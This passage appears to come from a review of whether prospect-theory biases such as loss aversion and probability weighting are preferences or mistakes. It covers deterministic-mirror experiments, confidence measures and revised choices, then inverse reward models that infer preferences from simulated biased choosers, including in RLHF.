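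*On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives this criticism. Sugden still maintains that the criticism applies to most of the field, and would judge policies by the opportunities they give people. Infante and colleagues would let a doctor use Bleichrodt and colleagues' correction to reconcile inconsistent data, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really wanted. The adviser is then responsible for choosing a row in the gamble table.

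### The components of a hybrid model

| Component | Grounds for calling it a preference | Grounds for calling it an error |
|---|---|---|
| Utility curvature | Expected utility theory allows any utility curve, so Bleichrodt and colleagues keep it | At small stakes, it is too strong to reflect concern about total wealth |
| Loss aversion | Bernheim and Rangel respect a refusal that no other choice contradicts | Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute it to how a problem is framed |
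| Probability weighting | People who know the odds may value certainty for itself | Bleichrodt and colleagues treat it as a bias in handling probabilities |
| Context effects | Kőszegi and Rabin point out that other options can affect how happy an outcome makes someone | Some economists assume that conspicuous features distort a person's true valuations |
| Noise | It may reflect tastes that the researcher can't observe | Armstrong and Mindermann class noisy choice as suboptimal planning |
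| Neural residual | It may capture something people care about that the theory omits | It may capture a mistake that the theory omits |

The usual justification for calling curvature a preference doesn't fit the way prospect theory measures it, even though curvature looks like the safest component to label that way. Suppose a person has $50,000 and their utility is total wealth to the power of 0.88. For a gamble with equal chances of winning $150 and losing $100, risk then lowers the value by only about two cents, from $25 to $24.98. When the same exponent applies to gains and losses from the current position, as in Bleichrodt and colleagues' correction, the gamble is worth only as much as a sure $17. An adviser who counts the difference as preference assumes that the person cares about changes in wealth for their own sake.

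For context effects, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A car's colour would stay the same, so it belongs to the option, but self-blame after losing a gamble would not, so an adviser should ignore it. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* challenges this because people may care about the experience of choosing, including guilt, pride and anxiety about responsibility. A person who refuses the 150/100 gamble to avoid blaming themselves might be glad if an adviser accepted it for them. Their refusals are then weak evidence of what they would want someone else to choose for them.

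Noise in a person's choices may be neither a preference nor an error in the ordinary sense. Ho and Griffiths describe resource rationality, the idea that people maximize expected utility given the effort computation takes and the limits of their minds. On this account, an erratic choice between two similar gambles can be a sensible way to save effort. An adviser with a calculator can compare the gambles with less effort, and so can correct the choice without implying that the person reasoned badly. Some biases may have the same explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that in practice it is extremely difficult to work out which limits and environments would make a given bias optimal.

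The residual is the hardest component to label because it has no fixed meaning. A modeller can still divide it by input. If part of it depends only on whether a gamble appears on the left or the right of the screen, almost everyone would agree to remove that part before giving advice. An adviser needs evidence other than the choices to decide how much of the rest to keep, including the 6 that the network added to the value of the 150/100 gamble in the earlier example.

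## Experiments that test whether a bias is a preference or a mistake

Choices between gambles can't show whether someone refuses the 150/100 gamble because they hate losing or because they misjudge its value. To learn more, experimenters can remove the risk while keeping the payoffs, make the comparison harder, ask people how sure they are, or point out an inconsistency and let them choose again. If a bias remains without the risk, it can't be a preference about risk in that task. Most of the disagreement is about whether the bias has the same cause when the risk is real.

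### Gambles with the risk removed

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) presented each gamble as 100 boxes of money. In one task, 90 boxes hold $25 each and 10 are empty. If the boxes are a gamble, the participant gets the contents of one randomly chosen box. If they are a "deterministic mirror", the participant gets the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50. Participants chose between the boxes and sure amounts that rose in $1 steps, and the amount at which they switched showed how much they valued the boxes. Because the mirror's payment is certain, anyone who values it at $19 is giving up money, whatever their attitude to risk.

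The 150/100 gamble would have a mirror with 50 boxes of +150 and 50 of −100. The mirror pays the average of the boxes, which is 25, for certain. A person who chooses nothing over this payment has made a mistake, because it carries no risk of loss.

In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued 12 gambles and their mirrors. Ten gambles offered a gain or loss of $25 at various probabilities. The other two measured loss aversion by finding how large a gain people needed to accept an even chance of losing $10 or $15. With real gambles, participants behaved roughly as prospect theory predicts. They overvalued a 10% chance of $25, undervalued a 90% chance, did the reverse for losses, and gave losses 1.5 to almost 2 times the weight of gains.

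Participants treated mirrors much like gambles. On average, the deviations associated with probability weighting were 97% as large with mirrors as with gambles, and those associated with loss aversion were 80% as large. People who deviated more with mirrors also tended to deviate more with gambles (a correlation of 0.62), and only 14% showed the pattern with gambles alone. Using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so hard arithmetic is probably not the cause. Among 113 students, who had more training and five times the stakes, the figures fell to 82% for probability weighting and 54% for loss aversion.

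Oprea concludes that these biases are largely mistakes, made by people who avoid the effort of working out what a gamble is worth, and that policy shouldn't treat them as preferences. People may still have a real dislike of losses, which could explain why loss aversion was somewhat stronger with gambles. Prospect theory also describes choices just as well if the biases are mistakes. Wakker (2025) argues in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* that the results support probability weighting and loss aversion, and that complexity helps to explain them.

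### Whether participants understood the mirrors

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) object that the experiment confused people. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median valuation of a mirror was at or close to its true value, while the median valuation of a gamble still followed prospect theory. According to a post on the research blog Data Colada, 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

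Careless answers can look like probability weighting. Suppose 70% of people correctly value a mirror at $2.50 and the other 30% pick amounts at random between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50 and raise the overall mean to $5.50, but the median stays at $2.50. If everyone instead moved their valuation 30% of the way towards the middle of the scale, the mean and the median would both be $5.50. The choice of statistic matters a great deal when some participants may not be paying attention.

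Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, defends using the mean. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, mean valuations of mirrors deviated in the direction prospect theory predicts for gambles, and the correlation between valuations of mirrors and gambles remained similarly strong. About three-quarters of all deviations were in that direction. But random answers would produce a similar imbalance, since 90% of the amounts between $0 and $25 are too high for a mirror worth $2.50, and 90% are too low for one worth $22.50.

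Oprea also points out that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each wrong answer before continuing. The error rate on questions about mirrors fell by more than half from the first question to the last. Participants who made more errors in training also deviated more with gambles, which suggests that they made little effort rather than that they mistook mirrors for gambles. This result also fits Data Colada's explanation that careless people give answers nearer the middle of any scale.

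Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested the role of confusion more directly. In one experiment, 1,200 people chose between a sure amount and a bag of tickets, each worth $30 or nothing. In the gamble, the bag paid the value of one random ticket. In the riskless version, it paid the average of all the tickets. The sure amount was $1 above the average in half the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would choose the sure amount 50% of the time.

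| | Took the sure amount over a gamble | Took the sure amount over the riskless version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 78% | 60% |
| With reminders that the riskless version had no risk | 76% | 53% |
| Participants with some comprehension errors | 75% | 58% |
| Participants with no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

The apparent risk aversion in the riskless version disappears among people who understand the task, but they remain just as averse to real gambles. This is good evidence that the two don't share a cause. None of these gambles involved a loss, however, so the comparison tests risk aversion at small stakes and provides little evidence about loss aversion.

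Simpler experiments also conflict. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made almost the same choices with mirrors as with gambles. Data Colada describes another, by George Wu, in which people were more willing to take a risk for an unlikely gain than for a likely one, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Bernheim and colleagues' results suggest that the outcomes of these comparisons depend heavily on how clearly the instructions separate the two tasks.

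People can still choose badly when they understand a task. In another of their experiments, Bernheim and colleagues asked participants to fill in a table of each option's probabilities and payoffs. In the riskless tasks, about a quarter of the objectively wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly. Failing a comprehension test can therefore justify discarding someone's choice, but passing it is weak evidence that the choice reflects what they want.

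### Uncertainty about one's own choice

Another approach is to ask people how sure they are. *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (Enke and Graeber, 2026) defines cognitive uncertainty as uncertainty about which decision is best, given one's own preferences. Researchers usually measure it after each choice, as a percentage. Earlier studies by Enke and Graeber, and by others, found that less certain people respond less to the facts of a problem.

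Moving uncertain valuations towards a middle value can look like a probability weighting function. Suppose someone unsure what a gamble is worth moves their valuation 30% of the way towards $12.50. They value a 10% chance of $25 at $5.50 and a 90% chance at $19.50, as though the probabilities were 22% and 78%. A more certain person who moves only 10% of the way acts as though the probabilities were 14% and 86%. Oprea cites experiments by Enke and Graeber as evidence that this insensitivity to probabilities accounts for much of probability weighting.

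A choice someone is unsure about isn't necessarily a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues found that people took the sure amount only 43% of the time when their confidence was below 50 out of 100, and 78% of the time otherwise. If low confidence indicates a mistake, then the mistake is taking risks. But the riskless tasks in the same experiment support the opposite conclusion. Participants showed apparent risk aversion in those tasks too, before Bernheim and colleagues took steps to reduce confusion. That would make the aversion to real gambles look like the mistake.

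Low confidence is hard to interpret partly because people can mean different things by it. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people for their reasons, the most important reason in half of the risky choices was that they couldn't know what they would receive. In only 22%, the most important reason implied that they might have chosen badly, for example because they hadn't thought carefully. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that people are often reporting uncertainty about the payoff, not about their decision.

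Enke and Graeber repeated this survey with 206 people and added a question. Where not knowing the payoff was the main reason, 74% of answers were that the risk made it hard to tell which option was best. Most people therefore seem to understand the confidence question. But Enke and Graeber accept that cognitive uncertainty doesn't always go with objective mistakes. They suggest that many anomalies reflect people's imperfect information about their own best choice, which is neither an unusual preference nor a plain mistake.

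Researchers can also estimate a choice's difficulty from the gambles themselves. Enke and Shubatt built a complexity index from features that predict how often people misjudge a gamble's average payoff. Oprea notes that the same features predict when people fail to choose the option with the higher average. One important feature is how much the options' payoffs differ beyond the difference in their averages. For example, an even chance of 26 or 24 and an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 both pay 25 on average, 5 more than a sure 20. The first gamble's payoffs differ from 20 by 5 on average, so the excess is zero. The second gamble's payoffs differ from 20 by 125 on average, an excess of 120, and it is much harder to compare with the sure 20.

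Enke and Graeber illustrate this with 948 problems from choices13k. In each problem, people chose five times between a gamble and a sure amount. The share of people who changed their answer at least once rose with the variance of the gamble's payoffs (a correlation of 0.53 with the logarithm of the variance). If a hybrid uses one response sensitivity for all problems, this extra noise may show up as a risk preference, as in the numeracy example.

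### Probability weighting as noisy perception

Some of the bias may arise before people compare options at all. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, model a person who represents a probability p by a noisy internal signal m and then makes the best estimate they can from it:

m = F(p) + ε

perceived probability = average of p, given m and the person's prior

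F is the encoding, and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. Where F is steep, nearby probabilities produce clearly different signals, so the person can distinguish them well. The prior describes which probabilities the person expects to meet. If the noise is small and p is far enough from 0 and 1, the average error in perception is approximately

d/dp [1/J(p)] + [1/J(p)] · d/dp [ln prior(p)], with J(p) = (F′(p)/σ)²

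The first term pushes estimates away from probabilities that people perceive precisely, and the second pulls estimates towards probabilities that people expect. Near 0 and 1, a third effect pushes estimates inwards because a probability can't lie outside that range.

For example, let F be the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is steepest near 0 and 1, and let the prior be flat. The average error is then 2σ² · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). With σ = 0.5, people perceive a 10% chance as about 13.6% on average and a 90% chance as about 86.4%. The average error is zero at 0%, 50% and 100%. The weighting curve in prospect theory has this shape. If people perceived all probabilities equally precisely, the distortion would be greatest at the ends, which is not what experiments find.

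Tong and colleagues tested the model on people's estimates of the percentage of dots of one colour, their prices for gambles, and their risky choices. They estimated the encoding from the data instead of assuming a formula. In all three tasks, the fitted encoding was most precise near 0 and 1, and the model predicted held-out data better than fixed weighting functions and rival accounts of noisy perception. In a new experiment, the percentages of dots clustered around two values, and the fitted prior shifted to match them while the encoding kept its shape.

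The dot displays matter because each has a correct answer, and people's estimates of it do not reflect a taste for risk. Distortion in these estimates is clearly an error, even if the person makes the best possible use of a noisy signal. The evidence is weaker for gambles, because participants usually read the probability as a number, and a flexible curve fitted to their choices could also reflect a real preference for certainty.

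### Letting people revise their choices

Researchers can ask people which rules they want to follow instead of setting the standard themselves. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), 110 participants, mostly students, decided whether each of six rules of rational choice should be used to make decisions for them that could affect their pay. They then chose between gambles designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Whenever a participant broke a rule they had selected, they saw the conflict and could change their choices, drop the rule, or leave both unchanged.

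| Rule | What it requires | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same choice when a problem is repeated | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | The same choice when a rejected option is removed | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | A over C, if A over B and B over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | The same choice when a part common to both options changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
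| Independence | The same choice when both options are mixed with the same third gamble | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | No choice of a stochastically dominated gamble | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Around 85% of participants selected each rule. Participants corrected 47% of their violations, and Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret these as mistakes by the participants' own standards. Correction rates differ greatly between rules, and the rules most relevant to prospect theory have few corrections or few observations. The money managers who changed their preference when the same payoff was removed from both options broke branch independence, but Nielsen and Rehbeck observed only 22 violations of that rule. Probability weighting also leads people to break independence, and participants corrected only a third of those violations.

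People who don't revise a choice don't necessarily prefer it. Participants corrected only 29% of their violations of dominance, the rule against choosing a plainly worse gamble, although 90% had selected that rule and hardly anyone could want the worse gamble. Many probably didn't see how the rule applied, or didn't think deciding again was worth the effort.

Participants may also revise their choices simply because an experimenter has shown them a conflict. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule, which about 10% of participants selected. Participants changed their choices to fit these opposite rules in 20% of conflicts. For the opposite of dominance, they did so in 7 of 16 conflicts (44%), a higher rate than for dominance itself.

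Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only rules for which they found robust evidence that people treat violations as mistakes. They confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives with 451 new participants, though the effects were smaller. They also cite earlier experiments in which people kept violating independence after reading arguments for it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), which modified Nielsen and Rehbeck's design, reports that nearly 70% of the clearly interpretable violations were intentional.

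### Adding these measurements to a hybrid model

A modeller could use such experiments to give a hybrid's components the labels that choices alone don't provide. With mirrors, for example, the model could have two equations:

value people act on for a gamble = U(x) + r(x)

value people act on for its mirror = EV(x) + r(x)

Here x describes the payoffs and probabilities, U is what the gamble is really worth to the person, EV is its average payoff, and r is a learned error that both tasks share. Because EV is known, researchers can estimate r from choices between mirrors and sure amounts, then subtract it from the value of the gamble to get U. Mirrors would also help identify the theory's parameters, because if the network changed r to offset a change in U, it would mispredict choices about the mirrors.

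This works only if people make the same error in both tasks. Oprea warns that risk itself may make a problem harder, in which case mirrors would understate the error. If some people confuse mirrors with gambles, as the critics argue, mirrors would overstate it. Suppose a person takes money at face value, uses the stated probabilities, and makes choices that imply a loss aversion of 2. The table shows what an adviser would recommend for the 150/100 gamble, depending on which result they use to decide how much of the extra weight on losses is error.

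| Evidence used | Share treated as error | Corrected loss aversion | Value of the gamble | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oprea's online participants, mean | 80% | 1.2 | 15 | Accept |
| Oprea's students, mean | 54% | 1.46 | 2 | Accept, barely |
| Participants without comprehension errors, median | About 0% | 2 | −25 | Refuse |

These shares describe groups, and an adviser would need mirror choices from the person concerned, since people differ widely in how much they deviate.

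A model could let stated confidence affect response sensitivity, so that choices made with low confidence count for less when it estimates values. This is safer than treating those choices as errors. Discarding every choice with a confidence below 50 would make Bernheim and colleagues' participants look more averse to risk, whereas correcting for their errors in the riskless tasks would make them look less averse.

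Revised choices give the most direct label, because the person decides what to correct. A modeller could estimate the parameters before and after revision and treat the change as error. But the way the experimenter presents a conflict may influence the revision. The method would also provide no label for almost half of the conflicts involving independence, the rule that matters most for probability weighting, because people left them unresolved.

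## Inferring preferences from simulated choosers whose preferences are known

Researchers can compare a model's answer with a chooser's real preference when the chooser is simulated, because they wrote the preference into the program. They can't do this with human participants, although mirrors and revised choices provide evidence about a bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives two reasons for using simulated choosers. Researchers can't assign people a single bias to study, since everyone has a mixture of them, including some that nobody has discovered. Asking people what they want and treating the answers as the truth wouldn't help either, because wrong assumptions about people's biases could make researchers misread those answers too.

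These simulations test what Ho and Griffiths call inverse models, which infer what people want by using a forward model of how they choose. If the observer's forward model matches the simulation, the test resembles the parameter recovery tests for amortized inference. It's more revealing to give the observer a wrong forward model and see how much the inferred preference changes.

### How a wrong forward model turns a mistake into a desire

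Suppose a person takes payoffs at face value, uses the stated probabilities and has a response sensitivity of 0.1. The 150/100 gamble is worth 25 to them if they care about losses as much as gains, and −25 if they care about losses twice as much. These two possibilities are equally likely beforehand. In both cases, the person overestimates how bad a loss will feel, which lowers the value they act on by 50.

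Two observers see the person refuse the gamble. One assumes noisy rationality, meaning that people act on their true values with only random errors, while the other knows about the mistake.

| | Noisy rationality | Correct model of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusal if losses count once | 8% | 92% |
| Chance of refusal if losses count twice | 92% | 99.9% |
| Probability that losses count twice, after one refusal | 92% | 52% |
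| The same, after three refusals | 99.9% | 56% |

If losses really count once for this person, the first observer has mistaken an error for a preference, and further refusals only make that observer more confident. The second observer has learned very little from the refusals but can offer a more informative choice. With a possible gain of 250 instead of 150, the person acts on a value of 25 if losses count once and −25 if they count twice. A single response then makes one of the two preferences 92% likely.

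### Temptation and false beliefs

An early inverse model of this kind comes from Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. It infers what someone likes jointly with what they falsely believe and how impulsive they are. The chooser walks through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat, and divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + k · d, where k sets how strongly they discount the future. (Wang and colleagues used a different formula for hyperbolic discounting.)

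Discounting of this kind can reverse a preference as the chooser gets closer to the options. Suppose k is 1, a vegetarian café is worth 9, and a doughnut shop two steps before it is worth 6. Ten steps before the shop, the café's discounted value is 9/13, or 0.69, and the shop's is 6/11, or 0.55. At the shop door, the shop's value is 6 and the café's is 3. A naive chooser, who doesn't foresee the reversal, sets out for the café and ends up eating doughnuts. A sophisticated chooser foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

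When someone heads for the café but turns off at the doughnut shop, the model infers that they are either very erratic or naive. If they are naive, they must value the café more than the doughnut shop, but not by enough to have resisted the doughnuts. The model can also account for the possibility that a chooser who walked past a closed noodle shop wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed.

In one test, the chooser ate doughnuts in two of three episodes and took the long route to the café in the other. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café. A version without impulsive discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% (±7 points) thought the chooser preferred the café, so they were close to evenly divided. People's explanations in two other experiments are better evidence that they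 make inferences like the model's. When 71 people explained single episodes in their own words, their three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's top three.

But other people's judgments are not the chooser's true preference. If a model agrees with them, that shows it relies on the same assumptions people make about one another, which Armstrong and Mindermann would call normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues want a better standard, and give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still get their values wrong.

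### When biased behaviour is more informative

Chan and colleagues had an observer infer the rewards of simulated choosers, and scored the inferences against the true reward. The choosers plan ahead by adding the reward of the next step to the value of whatever follows, and each bias changes one part of this calculation. For example, optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and short-sighted choosers ignore rewards more than a few steps away. The first tests used 20 randomly generated environments with 64 possible rewards in each. The score was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the observer gave to the true reward.

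When the observer knew the bias, almost every type had some strength at which the chooser's behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. For example, a perfectly rational person always accepts the 150/100 gamble, whether it is worth 5 or 25 to them. Someone with a response sensitivity of 0.1 accepts it 62% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second, so an observer can infer from repeated choices how much they like it.

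Short-sightedness had a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, where an observer who learned nothing would score 1.386.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Observer's score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way regardless of their preferences. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, which revealed their preference for speed.

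The exception was the bias modelled on prospect theory, which compresses rewards and gives negative ones extra weight but does not change probabilities. At every strength tested, the preferences of choosers with this bias were no easier to infer than those of rational choosers. These simulations therefore suggest that an observer should correct for loss aversion, but not that loss aversion provides extra information.

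An observer who wrongly assumed noisy rationality could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do much better than assuming noisy rationality. This is encouraging for models of people, since estimates of loss aversion vary so much between experiments. However, the observer must still know that the weight on losses is a bias.

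### How far a small error can shift the inferred reward

A model of people will always be slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much this harms reward inference. They first construct a case where a small error is disastrous. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer tries to infer a parameter θ, which determines whether high or low numbers are more rewarding. The person follows the observer's model exactly, except that when θ is close to 0, they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around the number 1. The interval is so narrow that the observer's model is almost perfect. But if the only choice the observer sees is 1, the observer will infer that θ is close to 1 when it is actually close to 0.

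Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a person for any dataset and any assumed model, as long as actions vary continuously. They consider the case unlikely in practice because the quirk has to fall exactly on the choices that the observer happens to see. Under a further condition, they prove a reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) · D

D measures the error in the human model. It is the average of ln(true probability of a choice / predicted probability), where the prediction uses the person's true reward. The condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each choice's probability to curve downward by at least c as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a reward rises, it can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Even sensible planning can break this rule. In one example,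 going up is the best move when the reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Suppose someone's true loss aversion is 1.5, but they act as though it were 1.6. With payoffs at face value and a sensitivity of 0.1, they accept the 150/100 gamble 38% of the time, while a noisy-rational model with the true value predicts 50%. D is then about 0.03. If loss aversion must lie between 1 and 2, c is about 1.1 and the bound on the squared error is 0.054. The observer will infer 1.6, so the actual squared error is 0.01. For a mistake as large as the earlier example's, which added 1 to the weight on losses, the bound exceeds any possible error.

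A good fit to people's choices doesn't guarantee that D is small. The observer who infers 1.6 predicts the acceptance rate of 38% perfectly, but D is still 0.03 because it measures how well the model predicts from the true value, 1.5. We therefore can't determine D from the accuracy scores of hybrid models, and to measure it for a real person, we would need to know what they want. Hong and colleagues also assume that the reward is identifiable.

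Hong and colleagues tested the relationship with simulated biases in mazes and a moon-landing game, and then with data from 10 people who played the game. The players' true goal was known because the game fixes the location of the landing pad. Players tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then gradually changed the observer's model from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation, and the error in the inferred location fell. This is useful evidence from real mistakes, but the researchers were moving the observer's model directly towards the correct model of the players. Modellers who don't have the correct model may improve their predictions without inferring the person's goal more accurately.

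### Prospect theory and learned components in the observer's model

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether prospect theory improves on noisy rationality. Simulated users compare the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians. Each action has 50 possible outcomes, which differ in features such as progress towards the goal, distance from people and collisions. The true reward is a weighted sum of five features. Some users evaluate actions by expected utility, and others by cumulative prospect theory with either the 1992 parameters or stronger biases, including a loss aversion of 3.

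One learner assumes that users follow expected utility with random noise. The other assumes prospect theory and estimates its parameters together with the reward weights. When the simulated users followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner chose substantially better actions. Its choices improved steadily with more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. When the users followed expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

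Tung and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they used no human participants. They define regret as the value lost by taking the learner's action instead of the user's, but they don't specify whether that value is the reward alone or the reward after prospect theory has transformed it. A robot that copies a user's loss aversion is doing what the user wants if value means the transformed reward, but it may be copying a mistake if value means the reward alone.

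Their learner has no neural network, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a learned component, a language model that estimates the probability that a bias influenced each comparison. A higher estimate lowers the response sensitivity for that comparison, so the choice affects the reward less. If three biased choices each have a sensitivity of 0.1 and one unbiased choice has 0.9, the unbiased choice initially has three times the combined influence of the other three.

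The tests used questions designed to elicit 29 known biases, and simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times out of four. The model trained with a fixed sensitivity gave the right answer less than 2% of the time, while the one trained with the adjusted sensitivity did so 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. The gain depended on whether the language model recognized the bias. The improvement over a fixed sensitivity exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, but was at most 1 point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time. The method also assumes that the annotator really prefers the unbiased answer, which is reasonable for errors of probability or logic but not for loss aversion.

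Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) reverse the problem in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* by fixing the reward and inferring the bias. Their simulated drivers plan using only the objects they notice. A driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice will drive over it and risk sliding into a parked car. An observer who assumes the driver notices everything might conclude that the driver doesn't much mind a crash. In a simple driving world, the researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and estimated each driver's biases from 125 journeys. They recovered the tendency to ignore traffic cones better than the tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a car is so large that drivers usually attend to cars anyway, so the bias rarely shows in their behaviour. For more realistic roads, the researchers replace the slow planning calculations with a trained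 network and keep the same theory of attention.

A more ambitious approach is to have a network learn the biases along with the reward. According to Hong and colleagues, Rohin Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn general biases from behaviour in several similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

*Humanline* (2025) also uses prospect theory, but treats distorted probabilities as part of human utility rather than removing them from the inferred preference. It trains generative models on outputs sampled according to the probabilities people perceive.

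### Where the right answer comes from

Simulated choosers have only the biases that researchers program into them. Tung and colleagues' second learner was built on the same kind of theory as the simulated users whose preferences it inferred best. Simulated users based on BEAST would have been a harder test. Real people also combine biases, but Chan and colleagues mostly studied biases one at a time.

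Researchers must also decide which parts of the simulated chooser count as preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that they could program the extra weight on losses into either the reward or the planner without changing any choice. The same inference would then be scored as right for one program and wrong for the other.

*From Observation to Intervention* describes a related ambiguity, in which a biased user in one environment behaves exactly like an unbiased user in another with differently scaled rewards. It therefore proposes intervening instead of only watching, and adapts techniques for tampering with a learning system's rewards to diagnose a user's bias.
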